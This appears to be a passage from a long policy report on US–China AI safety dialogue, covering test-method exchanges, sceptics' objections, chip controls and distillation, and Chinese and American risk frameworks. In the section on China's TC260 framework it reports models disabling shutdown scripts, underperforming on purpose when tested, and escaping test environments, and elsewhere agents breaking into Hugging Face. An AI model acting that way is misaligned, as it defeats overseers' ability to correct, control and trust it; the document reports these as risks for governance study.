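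The Brookings proposal puts red lines and limits on release last, after repeated meetings have restored a minimum of trust. The Lima understanding doesn't fit this order well, since no such series of meetings came before it. MacCarthy and Schonander can answer that neither president gave anything up. So they want to postpone only the limits that one side wouldn't accept unless the other did too, rather than all red lines.

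### Common ground without common rules

In January 2025 the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at Oxford University, published an attempt to find subjects on which the two countries already agree. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They set aside topics that seemed too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes, and then matched the remaining ones to the people best placed to discuss them:

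- Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies would explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, perhaps through the existing international standards bodies.
- Industry groups would admit Chinese companies or open separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance, which means tracing where a piece of content came from.
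- Track II participants would take up newer approaches to safety that governments have not settled on.

The recommendation on standards goes a little further than an exchange, because both sides would use the same test instead of only describing their own. They still wouldn't need common grades, just as two hospitals can use the same thermometer and disagree about when to admit a patient.

The method is limited because governments and companies don't always act on the documents they publish. The analysis also comes from outside China. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the work, lists no Chinese institution for any of its eight authors.

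Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington argues in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that each country's own laws should cover harm that stays inside its borders, such as a self-driving car accident. The US and China would cooperate only on the science of finding and containing dangers to everyone, such as models that automate cyberattacks. He points out that countries never agreed on a single treaty for genetically modified crops or stem-cell research.

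Castro would start with a shared record of incidents, such as a model producing malicious code, which researchers could use to compare failures and improve their tests. He would then add joint red-team exercises, with strict protection for intellectual property, and research on how to detect leaked models. The two countries would avoid repeating each other's experiments and reduce the chance of a major accident, after which third countries might impose overlapping test requirements on both.

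He claims that none of this requires trust, only technical competence and coordination. That is plausible for a record of public incidents but not for a joint red-team exercise, in which a developer would let a rival country's experts look for ways to misuse its model. He cites as precedent the joint work by American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear security. The best-known such programme, for protecting Russian nuclear material, began in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved, so it is weaker evidence of what two active rivals will do.

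Bessent's November offer to compare tests before release was close to these proposals and broader than the purpose he gave in May for the planned protocol, which was to share best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors. He added in November that the two countries' approach to every challenge "will not always converge" (remarks reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That expectation suits an exchange of methods better than a common scale.

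Gilad Abiri also focuses on the period before release but asks for more. In his Caixin article of 24 November, he called the September agreement a good first step, but noted that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he argues that an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle to this.

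Bessent's experts could spend years comparing tests that companies are free to skip. Abiri wants to discuss which tests should be mandatory. That could still fit the parallel approach, as long as each government writes the requirement into its own law without waiting for the other.

### Who could take part

An exchange needs people who know how to test models, and it will change little unless someone in each government can act on what they learn. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the trouble in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. They want future delegations to combine senior officials with specialists. The Asia Society is more critical of the American side and says that diplomatic and White House generalists staffed the talks, without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

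Its roadmap attributes the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about testing models have little power over them, while most of those who do have that power cannot run the tests. To set a threshold and keep to it, a government has to evaluate models, judge the danger to national security, weigh the effect on industry, negotiate with the other country and get a decision from its top leaders. No single body in either government does all of this. The table draws mainly on the roadmap's account of who does what.

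| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre; the National Nuclear Security Administration, for nuclear and radiological risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and some other members of CnAISDA |
| Judging security risks | National Security Agency; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; the armed forces |
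| Rules, standards and industry | Commerce Department, including export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission |
| Talking to the other government | Treasury, which leads the dialogue; State Department | Vice premier He Lifeng, who leads the dialogue; Ministry of Commerce; Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
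| Final decision | The president | Xi Jinping and the party's top leadership |

CAISI is the obvious American participant. It has more experience of testing frontier models than any other civilian agency, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all let it evaluate their advanced models. But those arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

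The reason for that pause was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, national security agencies work with CAISI to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. They use the results to decide whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of covered models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The United States will have an official threshold for one kind of danger, but a company whose model crosses it has no duty to do anything.

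The secrecy matters as much as the lack of a duty. American experts could not tell their Chinese counterparts what score puts a model over the threshold, and they might not be free to describe the tasks either. Cyberattack is first on the Brookings list, but it may be the subject the United States can share least about.

The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants third parties to gain such capabilities. The most experienced American testers work in secret in this field too. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. It also worked with Anthropic on filters for dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are learning the method behind those filters through an industry forum. So a safeguard may be easier to show to a rival than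 the test that revealed the need for it.

China's regulator has more formal power. The Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments and registration for generative AI services. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. These powers apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, and they don't place an independent evaluator inside a laboratory during training. The Chinese framework that covers deceptive or escaping models is only guidance.

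CnAISDA would be CAISI's natural counterpart, but it is a network of institutions and does not test models itself. Several of its members do, so the dialogue may push Beijing to give a few of them more authority. The foreign ministry can negotiate but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other agencies. The commerce ministry has trade tools, but higher-ranking planners can overrule it. Even He Lifeng is mainly responsible for finance and trade. The most closely related subjects are split between two members of the party's top committee, with Cai Qi overseeing internet control and security and Ding Xuexiang overseeing science and technology.

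Nobody at the meeting could announce a threshold and be confident that the rest of their government would follow it. Suppose testers from both countries agreed that ten networks out of twenty was the right threshold for calling a model dangerous. CAISI could recommend that figure, but the security agencies would still have their classified benchmark, and Bessent would speak for the government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could endorse the figure too, but the Cyberspace Administration would have to apply it to companies, the security ministries would want a say, and He Lifeng would need approval from above.

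A common scale needs someone in each government to be responsible for it, but testers can compare tests before that is settled. This is a better argument for starting with methods than the lack of trust alone. The Asia Society expects at least one to two years of work on a looser arrangement of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures.

### Whether methods are enough

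People who want a common classification reply that the two governments can't act together if they share test methods but not grades. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with links to Chinese state television, made this argument on 2 October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post named common standards for classifying and grading AI risks as the first subject for the November round, and argued that later coordination would be impossible if the two sides didn't define "major risk" in the same way.

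This objection is strongest for the incident channel. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and disables the records of three Chinese hospitals. If American officials report only incidents that affect five or more organisations, they won't report this one. Their Chinese counterparts, who expected a warning after the first hospital, will suspect a cover-up, even if the two sides have spent a year in useful meetings about sandboxes.

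Supporters of the modest view answer that negotiating over grades would turn into bargaining, with each government judging a proposed cut-off by which of its own companies would be affected. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

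The modest view also relies on the hope that technical meetings will build enough trust to address harder subjects later. The record is mixed. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its own Track II dialogue with Tsinghua to mutual interest, not mutual trust, which suggests that experts can keep talking for years without coming to trust each other. A technical subject also doesn't protect official talks from politics. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a veteran American diplomat, recalls that China suspended climate talks, along with military and law enforcement dialogues, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

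At the Brookings event, Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides begin with "selective sharing", without first settling every definition. They would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, and add to it over time. Yuyuan Tantian's post gives this idea some support, since the account also wrote that governments without a record of cases cannot learn how the risks develop. Officials who had discussed ten real incidents would find it easier to say which of them deserved a call.

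The two governments would still need a rule for deciding which new incidents to report. They could agree on one without a common scale, because defining a reportable incident doesn't require either government to grade the other's models. MacCarthy and Schonander already allow for a commitment to make contact between meetings when something "extraordinary or urgent" happens, and someone will have to decide what those words cover.

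## The case against, in Washington and in Beijing

Sceptics in Washington and Beijing dispute that the United States and China become safer when their experts talk about AI. People who want a common classification and people who only want to compare tests both assume this. Sceptics in Washington fear that an agreement would make the United States lose its lead, while those in Beijing fear it would make that lead permanent. Sceptics in both capitals also worry about what the other side would learn.

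### The American case: staying ahead

Bessent runs the AI dialogue, but he also firmly believes in winning the race. On 8 September, less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng in New York, he told a Washington audience that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Bloomberg thought he was answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may have been exaggerating for effect. But he made a similar argument to a House committee. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes him saying that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", and that keeping advanced chips from other countries is very important.

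American opponents argue that an agreement would protect the United States only while China kept it, whereas a lead in AI would protect it whatever China intended. If American models can find software flaws a year before Chinese models can, American companies have a year to repair them. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, added that nobody could check whether China was keeping its word. Unlike in the Cold War, he told Fox News, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported.

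In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks for a ban on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and an end to unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The two aims are compatible if a long lead gives American developers time to slow down without falling behind.

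*Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes the same case. It argues that export controls protect the democracies' large advantage in computing power and that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering it. But Amodei also writes that controlling the pace of AI progress worldwide will require China's help. He told CBS that the two countries might eventually agree on a speed limit for AI progress, though he expected this to be very difficult.

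In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the Americans may not be able to control it either.

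An American lead also does little to protect against accidents with American models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI models, and a longer lead would not have stopped them if they had targeted a Chinese hospital. Trying to widen the lead is risky too. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, and that the American AI boom relies on Chinese parts for data centres.

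### The American case: bad bargains and global rules

Some Americans worry that China would outnegotiate the United States. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and obtains easier terms. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under President Barack Obama. Both produced agreements that Washington later thought had disadvantaged American companies.

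Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. But his conclusion, that the administration should negotiate with "clear-eyed expectations", is advice on how to conduct talks rather than a reason to avoid them.

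Trump objects mainly to rules. In his speech to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he called superintelligence the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said he wanted to do nothing that might destroy its potential. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything else that could control or restrain the technology. He conceded that it has some bad elements, which governments must handle with great care. He had also said after meeting Xi that the two had agreed to some "joint guardrails".

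These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies limiting American companies but accepts an understanding between two leaders. In that case, he might accept Gong Ke's list of reportable accidents. Sun's framework for a broad range of countries would be harder for him to accept, because it could easily look like the global regulation he says he will not allow.

Chris McGuire told a panel that the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with such a dialogue, about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them within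 its own system.

Such estimates can go out of date quickly. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later, the two governments had announced a formal dialogue. McGuire may still be right about anything more ambitious than a dialogue, since the only known addition at Shenzhen was the unwritten understanding on military decisions.

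### The Chinese case: limits that favour the leader

Chinese officials and state media have made complaints similar to the view Sullivan attributes to Beijing, that American limits are a trap. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Associated Press noted that he singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a possible threat to China's critical infrastructure.

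The suspicion is well founded, because a limit rarely affects the leader and the follower equally. Suppose the best American model takes control of twelve of the twenty imitation company networks and the best Chinese model takes eight. If both countries agree to improve their models at the same slow pace, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Amodei's speed limit could have this effect, and he says openly that he wants a large gap.

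A fixed ceiling would have the opposite effect. If the two governments agreed that no model may take more than fifteen networks, the American developer would reach the limit first and the Chinese developer could catch up. Trump expressed a similar fear in September, when he warned that efforts to slow AI could let China overtake the United States. A limit may therefore disadvantage either side, depending on its form. Chip controls would also affect who benefits, because a country that cannot get enough computing power may never reach the ceiling.

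Chinese negotiators can also ask why they should accept limits on a danger that Americans are creating. According to the Los Angeles Times, American companies are racing to build general human-level AI, while China's strategy is to apply AI in particular industries. Sullivan said the Chinese side regarded talk of losing control over frontier models as "a bit abstract". This argument is weaker if Remler is right that Chinese laboratories would compete at the frontier if they had the chips.

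Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, said in a post before the Washington summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. The United States would have trouble meeting that condition, since Trump's June order imposes no duty on a developer whose model crosses the official threshold. But the condition may not have been absolute, because on 2 October the same account proposed that the next round start with common standards for grading risks.

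Few of these critics refuse to talk. The foreign ministry spokesperson who condemned "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's essay also said that all parties should work together on AI. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue. The critics mostly object to limits that Americans write and China obeys. Their objections apply less to a vocabulary that Chinese experts help to write, and Liu Chong, whose institute reportedly has ties to Chen's ministry, has already proposed one.

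### Chips, distillation and restricted models

The Chinese complaint about double standards gained new support on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, and covers customers from Russia, Iran and other listed countries too.

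The rule covers chips that are already abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that operators already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Before this change, the bureau advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

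The rule's origin is at least as awkward for the AI dialogue as its content. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Bessent leads the Treasury, so He Lifeng is discussing AI safety with the head of a department that helped cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The rule was also due to take effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

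China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, Global Times (2026) reported. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told the newspaper that the United States must take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Yet at the meeting Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. Chip controls evidently don't stop the leaders from discussing the subject, although they may reduce how much Chinese officials are willing to disclose.

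A Cold War precedent suggests that a country can withhold technology from a rival and still help it avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Many AI safety methods would be too complex to explain without giving away sensitive technical knowledge.

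Distillation is a harder obstacle to joint testing. On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024.

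The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. In an April memo, the White House had made a similar accusation but had not claimed that Beijing endorsed the activity. China's commerce ministry called the September charges groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". The agencies agree that distillation can be a legitimate technique, so the dispute is over whether these companies took something they had no right to.

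The dispute matters for assessment because evaluators and distillers both give a model difficult tasks and keep the answers. A Chinese team that thoroughly tested the network-breaking model would have a record of every successful attack. The record would be much smaller than billions of tokens, but it would contain the model's best outputs. A company that believes Chinese developers have copied its models is unlikely to invite Chinese evaluators to test the next one.

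However, if the American accusations are true, some of the dangerous abilities may already be in Chinese models. The White House also warned in its memo that copying strips out safety protections. The United States would then have more reason to want Chinese developers to test their models well, and it could help by explaining its testing methods without opening its own models.

Washington limited foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. Mythos 5 remains closed to foreigners, including allies, so Chinese testers could not check any grade the Americans gave it.

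### What joint technical work would leak

The fear of leaks is easier to examine than the claims about leads and traps, because it depends on what exactly the two sides would share. Bucknall and colleagues assess joint safety research against four risks:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide. Some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up or move ahead.
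- It could expose secrets about other technologies. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack would do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a hidden backdoor in shared software.

They consider these risks in four areas of work and judge verification and protocols less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. The table gives an example and the main danger for each area.

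| Area of work | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a backdoor |
| Protocols | Writing a common definition of an AI incident | Governments push for wording that favours them |
| Infrastructure | Building shared computers or testing software | A partner reuses it to develop stronger models, or tampers with it |
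| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to attack networks | Testers reveal elicitation methods, sensitive knowledge or the model itself |

Protocols are relatively safe to cooperate on because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two governments can define an AI incident, or decide what a report must contain, without giving each other access to their models. Verification is also relatively safe, because it checks a claim instead of looking for new facts. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

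An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its owner protects it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make backdoors harder to hide, but it would not stop inspectors from learning about a data centre's security during a visit.

Their analysis partly supports David Sacks. They describe methods for checking the use of computing power as new, and mathematical proofs of safety as far too weak for today's language models. So he has a strong case against relying on verification now. But if research on verification is among the safer things rivals can do together, the lack of good methods is also a reason to start that research.

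Evaluations rank lower because an elicitation method that one side shares for safety can also improve the other side's models. For example, testers use the prompt "think step by step" to bring out a model's ability, but it also improved language models' performance on many tasks, and some developers have built it into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous skill could also serve as a target for a developer who wants a model with that skill.

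Cooperation is riskier on some subjects than on others. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in joint tests for false or biased content, or in research on what makes a test reliable. Sharing general testing software such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Safety Institute developed, also reveals little. Tests involving cyberattacks and biology are much more sensitive, but experts could still discuss parts of them.

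For cyber tests, the two sides could discuss how they set up and score tasks, but would withhold unpublished software flaws, details of real networks, the strongest elicitation tools and records of successful attacks. For biology, they could explain how to compare people working with and without a model's help, and how to score the difference using harmless tasks. They would not share questions, answers or model outputs that could help someone make a dangerous biological agent.

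It is harder to say whether test scores are safe to share. A score alone doesn't explain how to attack a network, but a rival can use it to judge how capable a model is, and American agencies keep their cyber benchmark classified. Secure testing environments might help, since Bucknall and colleagues report early trials that keep the test data private. A developer could then run a foreign test without seeing its questions, although both sides would first have to trust the environment.

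The ranking rests on expert reasoning, because nobody has measured how much past joint projects leaked, and it doesn't weigh the benefits. Sharing a cyber test might be riskier than agreeing on a definition and still be more worthwhile. Bucknall and colleagues accept this and say their findings are no reason to avoid the riskier areas altogether.

### How far the objections reach

The objections are strongest against binding limits. A country that agrees to cap its models or stop training gives up something valuable, so it needs to know whether its rival is complying and whether the limit favours that rival. Neither country has a good answer to these questions yet. Even Amodei, who would eventually like a limit on the speed of AI development, treats it as a distant goal.

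Exchanging test methods doesn't bind either country, so Trump's objection to rules and the Chinese fear that rules would freeze the gap between the two countries apply less. The main difficulties are leaks, distillation and unequal access to models, which the two sides can reduce by choosing what to share. Discussing test design looks feasible, though a joint evaluation of an American frontier model looks out of reach for now.

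Most of the criticism doesn't apply to a shared vocabulary, because neither side has to transfer a model or verify a definition. Critics can still object to who writes the vocabulary and what it leads to. Chinese officials, for example, might worry that Washington would use an agreed "high" risk rating for open-weight models to justify new restrictions on Chinese companies.

Americans have a corresponding worry about international standards. Trade rules require countries to prefer such standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues consider misuse of this requirement the exception, but they describe how Chinese actors largely shaped international telecommunications standards and then used the requirement to impose them on foreign companies in China. So an American official could reasonably agree with Beijing on a list of reportable incidents but refuse to submit it to an international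 standards body.

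## Do the two countries already classify AI risks in the same way?

Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Brian Tse, quoted in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Tse is the founder of Concordia AI, an AI safety group based in Beijing and Singapore.

Published schemes in both countries list cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers. The schemes differ much more in how they set risk levels, because Chinese officials mainly grade how people use AI, while American companies grade what a model can do. Neither country has a single scale of its own.

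### China's national framework

China's official list of AI risks comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has issued an edition every September since 2024. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), less than two weeks before Xi reached Washington. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson pointed to the framework's updated risk classification when reporters asked about American warnings on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

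TC260 sorts risks into three categories. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as flaws in a model, its training data or the chips it runs on. Application risks arise when people use AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including, at the extreme, AI that humans can no longer control.

TC260 classifies risks by their source, so one dangerous model can fall into all three categories. If the model that breaks into networks hides its skills from testers, or gives itself access to a system without permission, TC260 treats that as an inherent risk. If it lets untrained people carry out complex attacks, that is an application risk. It is also an application risk if an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) starts an attack to help it finish a legitimate job. If people lost control of AI altogether, that would be a derivative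 risk.

TC260 illustrates these entries with reported cases. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and some performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test. Others broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and entered real systems. The last case sounds like the Hugging Face break-in, although TC260 names no company. American safety researchers worry about the same failures, and the official Chinese list is at least as specific about them as anything the US government has published.

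TC260 introduced five risk levels in the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, translates them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In a commentary for the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, Choi reports that the 2026 edition also has five levels. The level depends on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

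Two of those three criteria describe how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same model could get a low grade for drafting one town's school timetables and a high grade for setting drug doses in hospitals across a province. This suits a regulator supervising thousands of products, but it doesn't produce a single rating of how dangerous a new model is.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found the 2025 grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, so hospital and banking regulators could set different cut-offs even within China. Ten days after publishing the 2025 edition of the framework, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard. Version 3.0 puts more weight on grading and on matching safeguards to the level of risk, according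 to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores a level breaks no law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct. Guidance in China can also lead quickly to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 mapped out the technical standards needed for the first edition within about four months, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. By September 2026 China was also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

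### Yellow and red lines from Shanghai

A second Chinese scheme looks much more like the American ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers, and have since issued a second edition. The framework uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an unacceptable outcome.

In the first edition, a developer whose model approached a yellow line was supposed to add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line could lead to restrictions on the model's release or further development. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 analysis, gives the example of a red line for "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which the framework paired with standard biology tests.

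The yellow line draws on American practice. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the line before the framework existed, presents it as an extension of existing safety policies and cites Anthropic's as an example. Scientists in Shanghai and San Francisco therefore already share the basic idea that a developer should have to apply stronger safeguards once a model's abilities pass a certain point.

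The laboratory then tested real models against these lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas of risk, and no model crossed a red line in any. Most models reached the yellow line for persuasion, but none reached it for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. These results predate Claude Mythos Preview, so they don't indicate the cyber abilities of current models. The February 2026 update focused on five areas and added 17 harder scenarios to the cyber tests.

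The latest public account of the lines comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI in November. They take over red lines in areas that include cyberattack, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. To judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, they consider four things together:

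- where people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- which dangerous abilities it has
- how well society could withstand the harm

On this approach, the grade depends on access and defences as well as the score of twelve networks out of twenty. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues would set the warning point lower from the start, because the developer can't monitor how people use the model or take it back.

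DeepSeek added a third kind of scale in December. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels, which depend on how a model compares with other models:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its parameters.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. It needs a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing the parameters, DeepSeek must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a release in stages.
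- **L3:** It matches or beats the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the parameters unless it can show an adequate margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

The reasoning is presumably that a new model adds little danger when a stronger one is already free to download. But a model can fall from L3 to L1 when competitors overtake it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Liu Chong also wants levels that can change, but his would depend on the danger rather than on competing models.

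### What American institutions grade

The main American government text is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI. The framework describes how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage risk. It has no risk levels because organisations decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. A companion document from 2024 lists twelve risks of generative AI, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, false output, weakened information security and harmful bias. It combines this taxonomy with advice and, like the Chinese framework, is voluntary.

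CAISI has published evaluations of particular models, including a September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on ability, cost, security and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. It scored the models but didn't assign them risk levels. The only official threshold will be the classified cyber benchmark under Trump's June order.

In the United States, companies set most AI risk levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in one of these categories if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level,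 and also during development if the model is Critical.

A model is Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Anthropic sets its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differently from OpenAI. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These grades don't convert directly into OpenAI's, because Anthropic considers whether the weapon is new, while OpenAI considers whether the route to severe harm is new.

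Other companies define their thresholds differently. One of Meta's cyber thresholds is the automated compromise of a whole corporate network that follows best security practice, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). xAI and Magic, a smaller American developer, set theirs by test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares such policies and concludes that they cover similar risks but use different tiers. An American delegation that wanted to offer China a national scale would first have to get American companies to agree on one.

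### Categories from outside both countries

The International AI Safety Report's own three categories, which Chinese proponents would borrow, sort risks by cause:

- *Misuse* covers people who use AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud or manipulation.
- *Malfunctions* are failures of the AI itself, from unreliable answers to loss of control.
- *Systemic risks* come from wide adoption, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to decide for themselves.

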